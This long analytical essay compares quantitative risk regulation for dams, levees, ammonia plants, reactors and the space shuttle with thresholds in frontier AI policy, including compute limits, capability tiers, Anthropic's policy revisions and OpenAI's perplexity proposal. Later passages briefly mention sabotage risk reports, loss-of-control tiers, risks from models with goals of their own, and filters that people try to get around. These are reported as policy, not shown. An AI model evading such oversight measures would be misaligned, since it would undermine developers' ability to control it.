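At Moose Creek and in Dallas, risk analysis allowed a structure to stay in use although it failed an engineering standard. Critics worry that owners could use this to avoid necessary repairs. Fell and Rodd, who review safety assessments of large concrete dams in Australia, found that ANCOLD's engineering criteria and its risk criteria sometimes lead to different conclusions. The standard calculation treats a slice of the dam as if it stood alone, while risk analysts may include support from neighbouring concrete blocks or the valley sides. That support may be real, but its size is estimated with a computer model, and an owner who wants to avoid a repair has a reason to choose a favourable model.

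FERC normally accepts a dam that fully complies with good engineering practice. It will also generally accept a dam with a higher risk than good practice would achieve, if the owner reliably demonstrates that all risks meet the guidelines.

Defenders of risk analysis reply that a standard can be wrong for a particular site. The Dallas levees failed a test designed for a different kind of river, and spending a billion dollars on them would have left less money for more dangerous structures. This argument is convincing when engineers can name the assumption that does not fit and check it with measurements, as they could with how long floods last on the Trinity, but less so when a dam passes only because several uncertain probabilities multiply to a small number.

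The agencies have also tried to prevent misuse of risk analysis. The Bureau of Reclamation forbids designers to leave out a standard feature merely to save money, even if the estimated risk would stay below the guidelines. Designers must justify any departure from the design standards on practical grounds and get formal approval. USACE accepts risk analysis as a reason to relax a requirement as well as to tighten it, but two levels of safety officers must approve each exception to a mandatory standard, and a national oversight group must agree.

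The Bureau of Reclamation's rule is the safer model for new work, because a standard feature can protect against a kind of failure nobody has thought of. Existing dams are a harder case, because an owner who must bring every old dam up to the current standard must again treat all failures alike. A regulator could reasonably let owners use risk analysis to justify postponing such repairs, but require independent reviewers to check the few assumptions on which the result depends.

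### Recent revisions

The approach is spreading. The new edition of ANCOLD's *Guidelines on Risk Assessment*, which replaces the 2003 edition, describes risk assessment as the principal way to manage engineering risks at water dams. The Australian state of Victoria adopted the new edition in DEECA's *Strategic Framework for Dam Safety Regulation* (2024) and introduced safety cases, particularly for certain classes of dams. In the United States, the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO) says in its *FY25 Annual Report* (2025) that one of its goals is to encourage states to move towards risk-informed decisions.

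USACE revised its interim rules for risk-informed design in August 2025 and says they will eventually become part of its permanent regulations for dams and levees. A further bulletin, USACE (2026), *Incorporating Resilience to Nonstationary Hydrometeorological Conditions*, warns that where conditions are changing, past records of weather and river flow alone may no longer be a reliable basis for decisions. If large floods become more frequent, a dam's risk can rise above the guideline values even if the dam and the number of people below it stay the same.

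## How far calculated risks can be trusted

A regulator can enforce a risk target only if analysts can calculate a risk well enough to show whether it exceeds the limit. A dam owner normally gets an estimate from a single team of engineers and cannot know what another team would have found. In chemical safety, the European Commission has twice helped pay for an experiment in which several teams separately analysed the same ammonia plant.

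### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The first experiment ran from 1988 to 1990 and involved 11 teams. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the plant had a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the results differed very widely and that the organisers could not explain why in enough detail. Pasman and Fabiano call this spread an "Achilles heel" of risk analysis in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments*.

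The second experiment, which ran from 1998 to 2001, was designed to find those reasons. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe it in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The seven teams came from experienced organisations, including Britain's HSE, the Dutch institute TNO and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. They analysed a real ammonia store, which the organisers disguised with invented surroundings. The teams visited it, received the same documents and agreed on common assumptions. Each team then looked for possible accidents, assessed the risk with its own methods and analysed the same 11 reference accidents. Six teams calculated accident frequencies, while the seventh only counted how many safety barriers would have to fail for an accident to happen.

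For some accidents, the teams' highest estimate of the yearly frequency was at least 20,000 times their lowest. The organisers then settled details that the teams had interpreted differently and asked them to recalculate.

| Accident | Highest frequency divided by lowest, at first | After recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A ship's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 615 |
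| A truck's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A pressurised tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
| A tank truck bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about the pipe came from an unclear question. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one had assumed the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. Once they all assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours, their answers agreed to within a factor of six.

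The truck's loading arm was harder to assess. One team considered four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the arm badly. Published data existed only for a breaking arm, so the team had to guess the rest, and its guesses dominated the result. Without that team's estimate, the highest and lowest estimates would have differed by a factor of 40. The spread even grew for the tank truck, because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as basically one to two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100), except for the truck's loading arm. In their own figures, the differences are also larger than that for the ship's loading arm and the tank truck.

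The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. They calculated the distance at which half an hour's exposure would kill about 1 in 100 people. For a ship's tank leaking onto the water in unfavourable weather, the answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Experts knew too little about such spills, and the teams' estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 percent. For the refrigerated tank, the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the whole tank vanished at once, others that the outer concrete wall still held the liquid, and one that 40 percent of the roof broke open.

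Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk. They also found that two teams could take different failure rates from the same data source, and they call such differences "operational" uncertainty because analysts' choices cause them, rather than gaps in science. Each team's error margin would not necessarily reveal these differences. In an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the margins that teams gave for their estimates were much narrower than the differences between teams.

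### What the spread does to a decision

The differences shrank when the teams combined all accidents into one map of individual risk. Five teams produced comparable maps. The Dutch limit for homes is a risk of 1 in a million a year. One team calculated that the risk falls to this level at an average of 820 metres from the plant, and another calculated 1,676 metres. The larger zone covers about four times as much land. For a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the distances ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

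Societal risk varied more. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the number of people an accident would affect ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. The Dutch guide value was 10. The organisers had deliberately put a dense population around the plant, so every team that calculated the risk put it above the guide value. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 100 can still show whether a plant meets the limit if the risk is far enough from it, but close to the limit the result depends on which team the owner hires.

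Safety rules that leave out probability still depend on uncertain calculations. The French approach of the time based safety zones on how far an accident's effects would reach. For a burst pressurised tank, one team calculated a zone of 570 metres and another calculated 3,800 metres. Germany's fixed distances avoid such disputes, but any error in the calculation behind them affects every site.

### Calculation and experience

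Even if teams calculating the same risk agreed, they could all be making the same mistake. The spread of a gas cloud is one of the few parts of a risk calculation that researchers can test directly. In *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, Gant (2025) reports how 21 teams modelled ammonia releases from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. At any given distance, the predicted concentrations spread by up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements. Teams that used the same model mostly got different results. With suitable inputs, though, most models met the usual standard of accuracy. Elaborate computer simulations did no better overall than simple charts based on past experiments.

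Accident frequencies are much harder to test, because a single dam or reactor rarely operates long enough to have the accident in question. Large dams have historically failed at a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, often while the reservoir was filling for the first time. This average is a poor guide to the risk of an old dam with a particular weakness. An owner can check the total number of failures across all its dams, but even that is a weak test. An owner of 360 dams has an 84 percent chance of going fifty years without a failure if each dam's yearly failure probability is 1 in 100,000, and still has a 17 percent chance if the probability is ten times higher.

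Dutch calculations have probably overestimated the risk of piping, since some gave higher flood probabilities than dike managers expected from experience. During the high water of 1995, water carrying sand welled up behind some river dikes, but the dikes held. Part of the explanation is that a calculated chance of failure can reflect what engineers don't know about the dike as well as random variation. If engineers think a certain water level has a 1 in 5 chance of undermining a dike, most of that uncertainty may concern soil they have not sampled. The soil is the same at the next flood, so a dike that has withstood that level once will probably do so again, unless the earlier flood was shorter or left hidden damage. Engineers can therefore use the floods a dike has survived to correct the calculation.

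The operating record of nuclear reactors suggests that an early estimate of their risk was too low for the world's reactors, though it does not show by how much. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study calculated that a typical reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt. Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so at that rate one core melt would be expected. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone account for five. But the study covered American designs, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima as one accident leaves three, and when one accident is expected, three or more would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. The record shows more clearly that a single cause can defeat several reactors at once, which analysts miss if they treat reactor failures as independent.

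The space shuttle is a clearer case. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster, reported that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million. Their estimate reflected confidence in the programme more than a full quantitative risk assessment, so the case is stronger evidence of the danger of accepting estimates from people who want flights to go ahead than of a flaw in the method.

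### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some targets involve probabilities so small that no record could ever confirm them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such numbers do not mean what they appear to mean. If a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The probability that matters also includes the case in which the argument is flawed:

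P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000.

1. The sound case contributes 10^-9 × 0.999, or about 10^-9.
2. The flawed case contributes 10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7.
3. The total is about 1.01 × 10^-7, a hundred times the reported figure.

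Refining the original calculation would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the flawed case. The next table applies the same two assumptions to other results.

| Calculated probability | Where a number of this size occurs | Probability including a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | American guideline value for dam failure | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | Dutch limit for homes near chemical plants | 1 in 910,000 |
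| 1 in a billion | Old Dutch guide value for 1,000 deaths | 1 in 9.9 million |
| 10^-40 | A physicist's remark on the risk of experiments | 1 in 10 million |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40. Under these assumptions, a calculated probability of 10^-40 is no more reassuring than one of 10^-12.

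A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

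The argument also applies to an actual safety report. Before the RHIC, an American particle collider, started up, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of the calculation's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. After the collider had been running for five years, other researchers found a flaw in the broader case for its safety. That case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here to notice if it had not. The corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, so this flaw had not concealed a danger.

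One objection is that a flaw in a risk calculation could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but when the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, the true risk can be at most 1 in a billion lower, while it could be far higher. A second objection is that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out.

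The main difficulty is estimating the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In their example, Ord and colleagues set it at 1 in 1,000 and get a total probability of 1 in a million. With 1 in 100 million, the total would stay close to the reported 1 in a billion. The formula therefore improves a risk estimate only if someone can justify that number. For dams, the historical failure rate offers a starting point. The previous section's hypothetical dam above a city had a calculated failure probability of 1 in 2 million, below the Bureau of Reclamation's cut-off of 1 in a million. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and the dam is then no better than the historical average of 1 in 10,000, its failure probability is about 1 in 670,000. That is above the cut-off, which supports the USACE and FERC requirement for a special review of such dams.

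The remedy is to add independent arguments. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only one case in a million. The later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider worked somewhat like this. It argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would keep their electric charge, and that old stars would not exist if stable, neutral black holes were dangerous. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that it is real. Seven chemical teams sharing the same set of old failure data would provide much less protection, because an error in the data would affect them all.

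### Making results comparable

The ammonia experiment partly supports the argument, familiar from the Dutch flood standards, that a ranking can be sound even if the numbers are not. After the recalculation, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked failure of the ship's loading arm as the most likely of the reference accidents, although their estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of 615. Four of the six ranked the tank truck as the least likely to burst, and the other two chose the refrigerated tank. The team that only counted barriers reached quite different conclusions because it did not consider how reliable each barrier was.

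But a good ranking does not help an authority decide whether to approve a single new plant if it must know whether the plant's risk is above or below 1 in a million. A ranking can also be wrong if the analysts used different methods for different items.

The Netherlands dealt with the differences between analysts by prescribing how they should calculate risk. In *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002), five sets of Dutch methods and software produced results for an imaginary plant that were largely within a factor of ten of each other. The participants were supposed to follow the same official guidelines, but all of them departed from them somewhere, and Ale and colleagues did not expect the authorities to notice such departures in practice. Ale and colleagues thought closer agreement would be hard to achieve unless the guidelines became law. In 2008 the government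 made a single software package, SAFETI-NL, and a detailed manual compulsory for land-use planning.

In *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (2013), RIVM specialists Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues reviewed five years of experience with the method. Results had become much more uniform, and companies and authorities argued less. Inspectors could rerun the calculation from the company's input file, and sometimes found that the data in the file did not match the report. The prescribed method thus gave a risk target some of the advantages of a fixed standard.

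The method also had disadvantages. The failure rates in the manual came mostly from collections made in the 1980s, with original data going back to the 1960s. The method used the same failure rate for all types of pressure vessels, so a company that improved its maintenance or added a safety device had trouble getting credit for it. Updating the software was expensive because it meant changing the law, and because a better model could put existing homes in violation. In five years, only two companies asked to use a different model. Four days of training were enough for a licence, and the quality of the calculations varied widely.

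Uijt de Haag and colleagues also warn that uniform results look more accurate than they are. For a storage tank, the method considered only three accidents: the tank bursts, it empties in ten minutes, or it leaks through a 10-millimetre hole. With so few accidents, the calculated risk may barely change over hundreds of metres, so a slightly different failure rate can move the 1 in a million line a long way. Yet a shift of a few metres could decide whether a house was legal. Pasman and Fabiano call prescribing one model "scientifically unsatisfactory", because it hides disagreement without making the result more realistic and may discourage improvement.

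That criticism is right about the science, but a regulator also has to treat similar plants alike. A prescribed method does this better than a free choice of consultant, provided the regulator treats the result as an agreed yardstick and regularly compares it with new evidence. The result is a poor basis for comparing a chemical plant with a dike or a dam, because the conventions behind the numbers differ.

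### Margins and minimum requirements

A regulator can also allow for error by requiring more safety than the calculated risk makes necessary. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's rule of thumb, a repaired dam should have a tenth of the guideline risk, so it would still meet the guideline if the estimate were ten times too low. The Dutch manual's revised failure rates use the upper end of the statistical range where possible. A margin protects only against errors in the quantity it applies to. Raising a dike, for instance, does little to prevent piping. Adding margins at every step can also make the overall result far too cautious, as happened in the first Dutch dike assessments.

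Fixed minimum requirements, such as a filter inside a dam, can also protect against failures the analysts never thought of. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with calculations of the wider risk. Combining the two is the strongest practical answer to flawed arguments, because the requirement still applies when the calculation is wrong. But engineers derive such requirements from past failures and can also overlook a new kind of failure, as the builders of Teton Dam did.

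### When estimates have been usable

Failure data made the greatest difference. Once the chemical teams agreed on the length of an ordinary pipe, for which there were published failure rates, their estimates came within a factor of six of each other. Their estimates remained far apart for mistakes by people connecting a truck, for which they had no data. Data on small, common failures can also test a model of large ones. If a model predicts ten small leaks a year and a plant has a hundred, nobody should trust the model's estimate for a burst tank.

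Old data are useful only while the technology stays much the same. Failure rates from the 1960s are still of some use for a steel pressure vessel of a familiar design. RIVM's specialists found that their prescribed method did not always cover new technologies adequately. They recommended first checking whether the substance, process, equipment or way of working was new, in which case analysts might have to change the method. Frontier AI is new by this test, and Touzet and colleagues add that it lacks historical data.

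Analysts also have to understand how the harm comes about. The teams' results were fairly uniform for flow from a short pipe connected to a tank, which follows a textbook formula. Where they did not understand the mechanism, as with ammonia spilled on water, they disagreed about whether the danger ended at the next building or the next town. The designers of Castle Bravo had the mechanism wrong, and more data on it would not have helped them.

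These conditions are easier to meet for a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 than for 1 in a billion. A regulator can set the target for an intermediate event that happens more often, such as a leak or the failure of one barrier, and check it against the observed rate. The probability that such an event leads to many deaths must still be calculated, and the barriers may fail together, so a low rate of small events supports the final figure but doesn't prove it.

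## AI rules written as fixed triggers

Because there is so little historical data for calculating probabilities, most rules for frontier AI use compute or capability thresholds instead. A company whose model crosses a threshold must act, for example by reporting to a regulator or adding safeguards.

### Counting operations

Training a model takes a vast number of additions and multiplications. For the first and usually largest stage, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

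operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that it learns from. Before renting any computers, a developer can calculate that training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

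California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. According to the National Law Review, a company that has trained a model above that threshold, or has started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. If its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis by the California State Assembly defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It notes that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures, though companies must explain whether and how they manage the risks. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

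Crossing either threshold only brings a model under scrutiny. A company may still train a model as large as it likes, so neither number is a safety limit like the height of a dike.

### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Whether a law applies to such a model depends on what counts toward the law's threshold.

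SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The AI Act's recitals also include computation used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate data. On a plain reading of the California text, the total is 8 × 10^25, below the state's threshold of 10^26. In the EU, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, eleven times the threshold of 10^25.

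*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, reports a clarification on social media that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. The figure is therefore roughly comparable with California's count, so most Claude models of 2026 probably fell outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model and needed no transparency report under that law. The figure does not put any of them outside the EU's rules, because the EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

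SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guesses that the largest Claude models exceeded 10^26 operations. One such training run is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But a rival that reached the same capabilities without crossing the threshold would have no duties under the law, however large its revenue.

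This could become common. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay. He expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, even if it put no limits on its own research. Nesov's guesses illustrate how quickly a threshold can become outdated. If one of the largest Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and new methods have since cut the requirement threefold, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations.

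机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the American threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold every year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress. Lawmakers would then have to lower the threshold again, and each reduction would cover more companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

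Some states have tried using spending as the trigger. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A trigger based on yearly spending may last longer than one based on a single training run. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. However, spending is a poor measure of what a particular model can do, and a spending trigger would also cover a company that spends heavily on something harmless.

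The disclosure also weakens a common argument for compute thresholds, which is that outsiders can verify them. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said people tend to overestimate how much computation the company's models take. Outside estimates were too high until the company published its own statement. An inspector can measure a dike without the water board's help but needs the developer's records to count a model's operations.

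### Thresholds for what a model can do

Capability thresholds directly address the problem of better algorithms, because a model that can help build a weapon crosses the threshold however little computing power its developer used to train it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written such thresholds into a voluntary safety framework.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability levels in each area. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the "Critical" level could create new ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards during development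 as well. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company's evaluators run tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model reaches one, the company must make a documented case that the risk is acceptable before releasing it.

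The EU's Code of Practice, which all three companies have signed, makes this practice a way to comply with the AI Act. A signatory must define "systemic risk tiers" for each of four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The tiers must be measurable, describe capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory may add other measures, such as risk estimates. It must then explain how it uses the tiers, with a margin for error, to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

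The Code thus specifies the form of the trigger but lets each company decide where to set it. Two signatories can set their tiers at different levels, and the Commission's AI Office would have to judge each company's reasons. Under the Dutch flood law, by comparison, parliament sets the numerical standard and the water boards carry out the tests.

### One threshold, from definition to safeguard

The longest-standing threshold concerns people without expert training. Several companies have specified in advance that, without sufficient safeguards, they would not tolerate a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for this capability, in which evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack. One group has access to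 the model and the other does not, and the evaluators measure how much the model raises the success rate.

Suppose 4 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 20 succeed with it. With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +53 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference or a very large one. A larger trial would narrow the range but take longer and cost more, and a newer model might be ready before it ended. The definition also gives no threshold for how many percentage points of help are too many, so the evaluators have to choose one.

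Crossing this threshold required Anthropic to apply its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes, in its online policy history, the four layers it planned in October 2024. It would vet users who needed looser restrictions, filter questions and answers automatically in real time, run slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and respond quickly when someone found a way around the filters. Separate security measures protected the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy. For example, no employee could keep permanent access to the weights, and access required approval from more than one person.

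Anthropic first switched these safeguards on in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was past the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. A company that adds safeguards when in doubt doesn't have to decide exactly where the threshold lies. The approach works as long as the safeguards are not too great a burden, and filters that block questions about pathogens are a small burden compared with halting a model's release.

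### The threshold Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's other main threshold concerns AI that does AI research. In March 2025 the company split it in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper one was the ability to speed up progress dramatically. If a model passed the lower threshold, the company had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

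On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 the same day. When it launched the previous model, it had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than that one.

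The promise was sensible because it achieved much of what the threshold was meant to achieve, without anyone having to prove that the model had crossed it. But it also meant that the threshold no longer worked as a trigger. A trigger is supposed to mark when a company's duty begins, and Anthropic's evaluators could no longer say with confidence whether their model had crossed it.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

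| In effect from | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | First policy |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Doubled the interval between tests to six months |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Split the AI research threshold; added one for help to state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite, with safety roadmaps and risk reports |
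| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in outside reviews |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

The earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were "if-then" commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would not train it further or release it without the matching safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put some of the most demanding safeguards in the second group. It kept capability thresholds, but the company's main duties became publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports covering all its deployed models.

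Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Defenders can also cite the February statement to argue that a threshold rule is arbitrary when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that a detailed risk report gives outsiders more to judge.

Critics reply that the old policy named a point at which the company had to stop, whereas under the new one risk can rise from one report to the next without ever reaching such a point. Under Version 3.1, for example, Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it, but any company has that freedom without a policy. Anthropic used this freedom in November 2026, when it delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The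 delay is evidence that a company can slow down without a binding trigger, though Anthropic chose the length itself and nobody could have held it to a longer one.

Anthropic's record before 2026 also matters for judging the rewrite. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which can make the model look weaker than it is. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, which was equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests and noted in the new policy that its techniques could not yet predict such a margin with confidence.

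Each change has a reasonable explanation, and some made the policy stricter or clearer. Version 3.1, for instance, specified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. But Anthropic, whose products the policy restricts, has written eight versions of it in 32 months. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders took effect about a week before the company first had to meet the ASL-3 security standard. Dutch dike managers cannot rewrite a flood standard they fail to meet, although the twelve-year reviews of those standards would be too slow for AI.

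### A limit on how well a model predicts text

The proposals of November 2026 go further than the existing rules, because a developer that crossed one of the new triggers would have to stop. On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. He published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 with the proposal.

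Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Then

loss = −(average of ln p), and perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 4, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum value.

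According to 机器之心, Pachocki gives four reasons for choosing this measure: one number covers a wide range of abilities, it does not reach a ceiling as ordinary tests do, it can warn of abilities for which nobody has yet designed a test, and a developer can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning starts. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that he concedes: results are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to specific dangers, they miss progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

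A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made the idea part of a broader position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Progress past each capability threshold would require showing that safeguards are sufficient. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The wording gives some support to that reading, since OpenAI calls the limits "evolving" and does not give a number for the first one.

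**Tokenisation.** Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the training data and on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If the first model's tokeniser cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the second's into 200, the losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and the perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference. The choice of text still matters, and companies now use their own. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but these figures can't be used to tell which model is better. This seems the easiest of the objections to the proposal to meet. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared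 set of texts for all companies.

**Later training.** The strongest objection comes from the published numbers. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, explains that the index combines results from many tests and places models and tests on one scale of difficulty.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
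|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. Three successive Claude Sonnet models likewise had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years later. A regulator who watched only this measure would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress in that time.

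The relationship can also shift the other way. 机器之心 reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in the capability index. So a limit that corresponds to one level of capability this year may correspond to another next year.

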